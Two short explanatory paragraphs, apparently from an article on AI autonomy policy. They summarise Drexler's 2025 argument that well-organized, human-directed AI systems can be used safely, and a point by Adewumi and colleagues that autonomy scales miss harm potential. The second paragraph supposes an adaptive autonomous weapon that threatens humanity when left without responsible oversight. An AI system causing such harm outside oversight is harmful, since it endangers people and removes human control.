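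In the 2025 essay, Drexler rejects a different assumption behind many proposed restrictions, that advanced AI can't be used safely until researchers solve alignment. He warns that policies based on false premises have unintended consequences. He doesn't defend full autonomy, and his design leaves the choice of plans to people. The practical disagreement is about whether good organization can make very capable systems safe enough to use.

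The scales also don't measure how much harm a system can do. Adewumi and colleagues say that even an autonomous weapon at the second level, which adapts to its surroundings but sets no objectives, would threaten humanity's existence without responsible oversight. By contrast, a program that invents its own goals in a sealed game might threaten no one.
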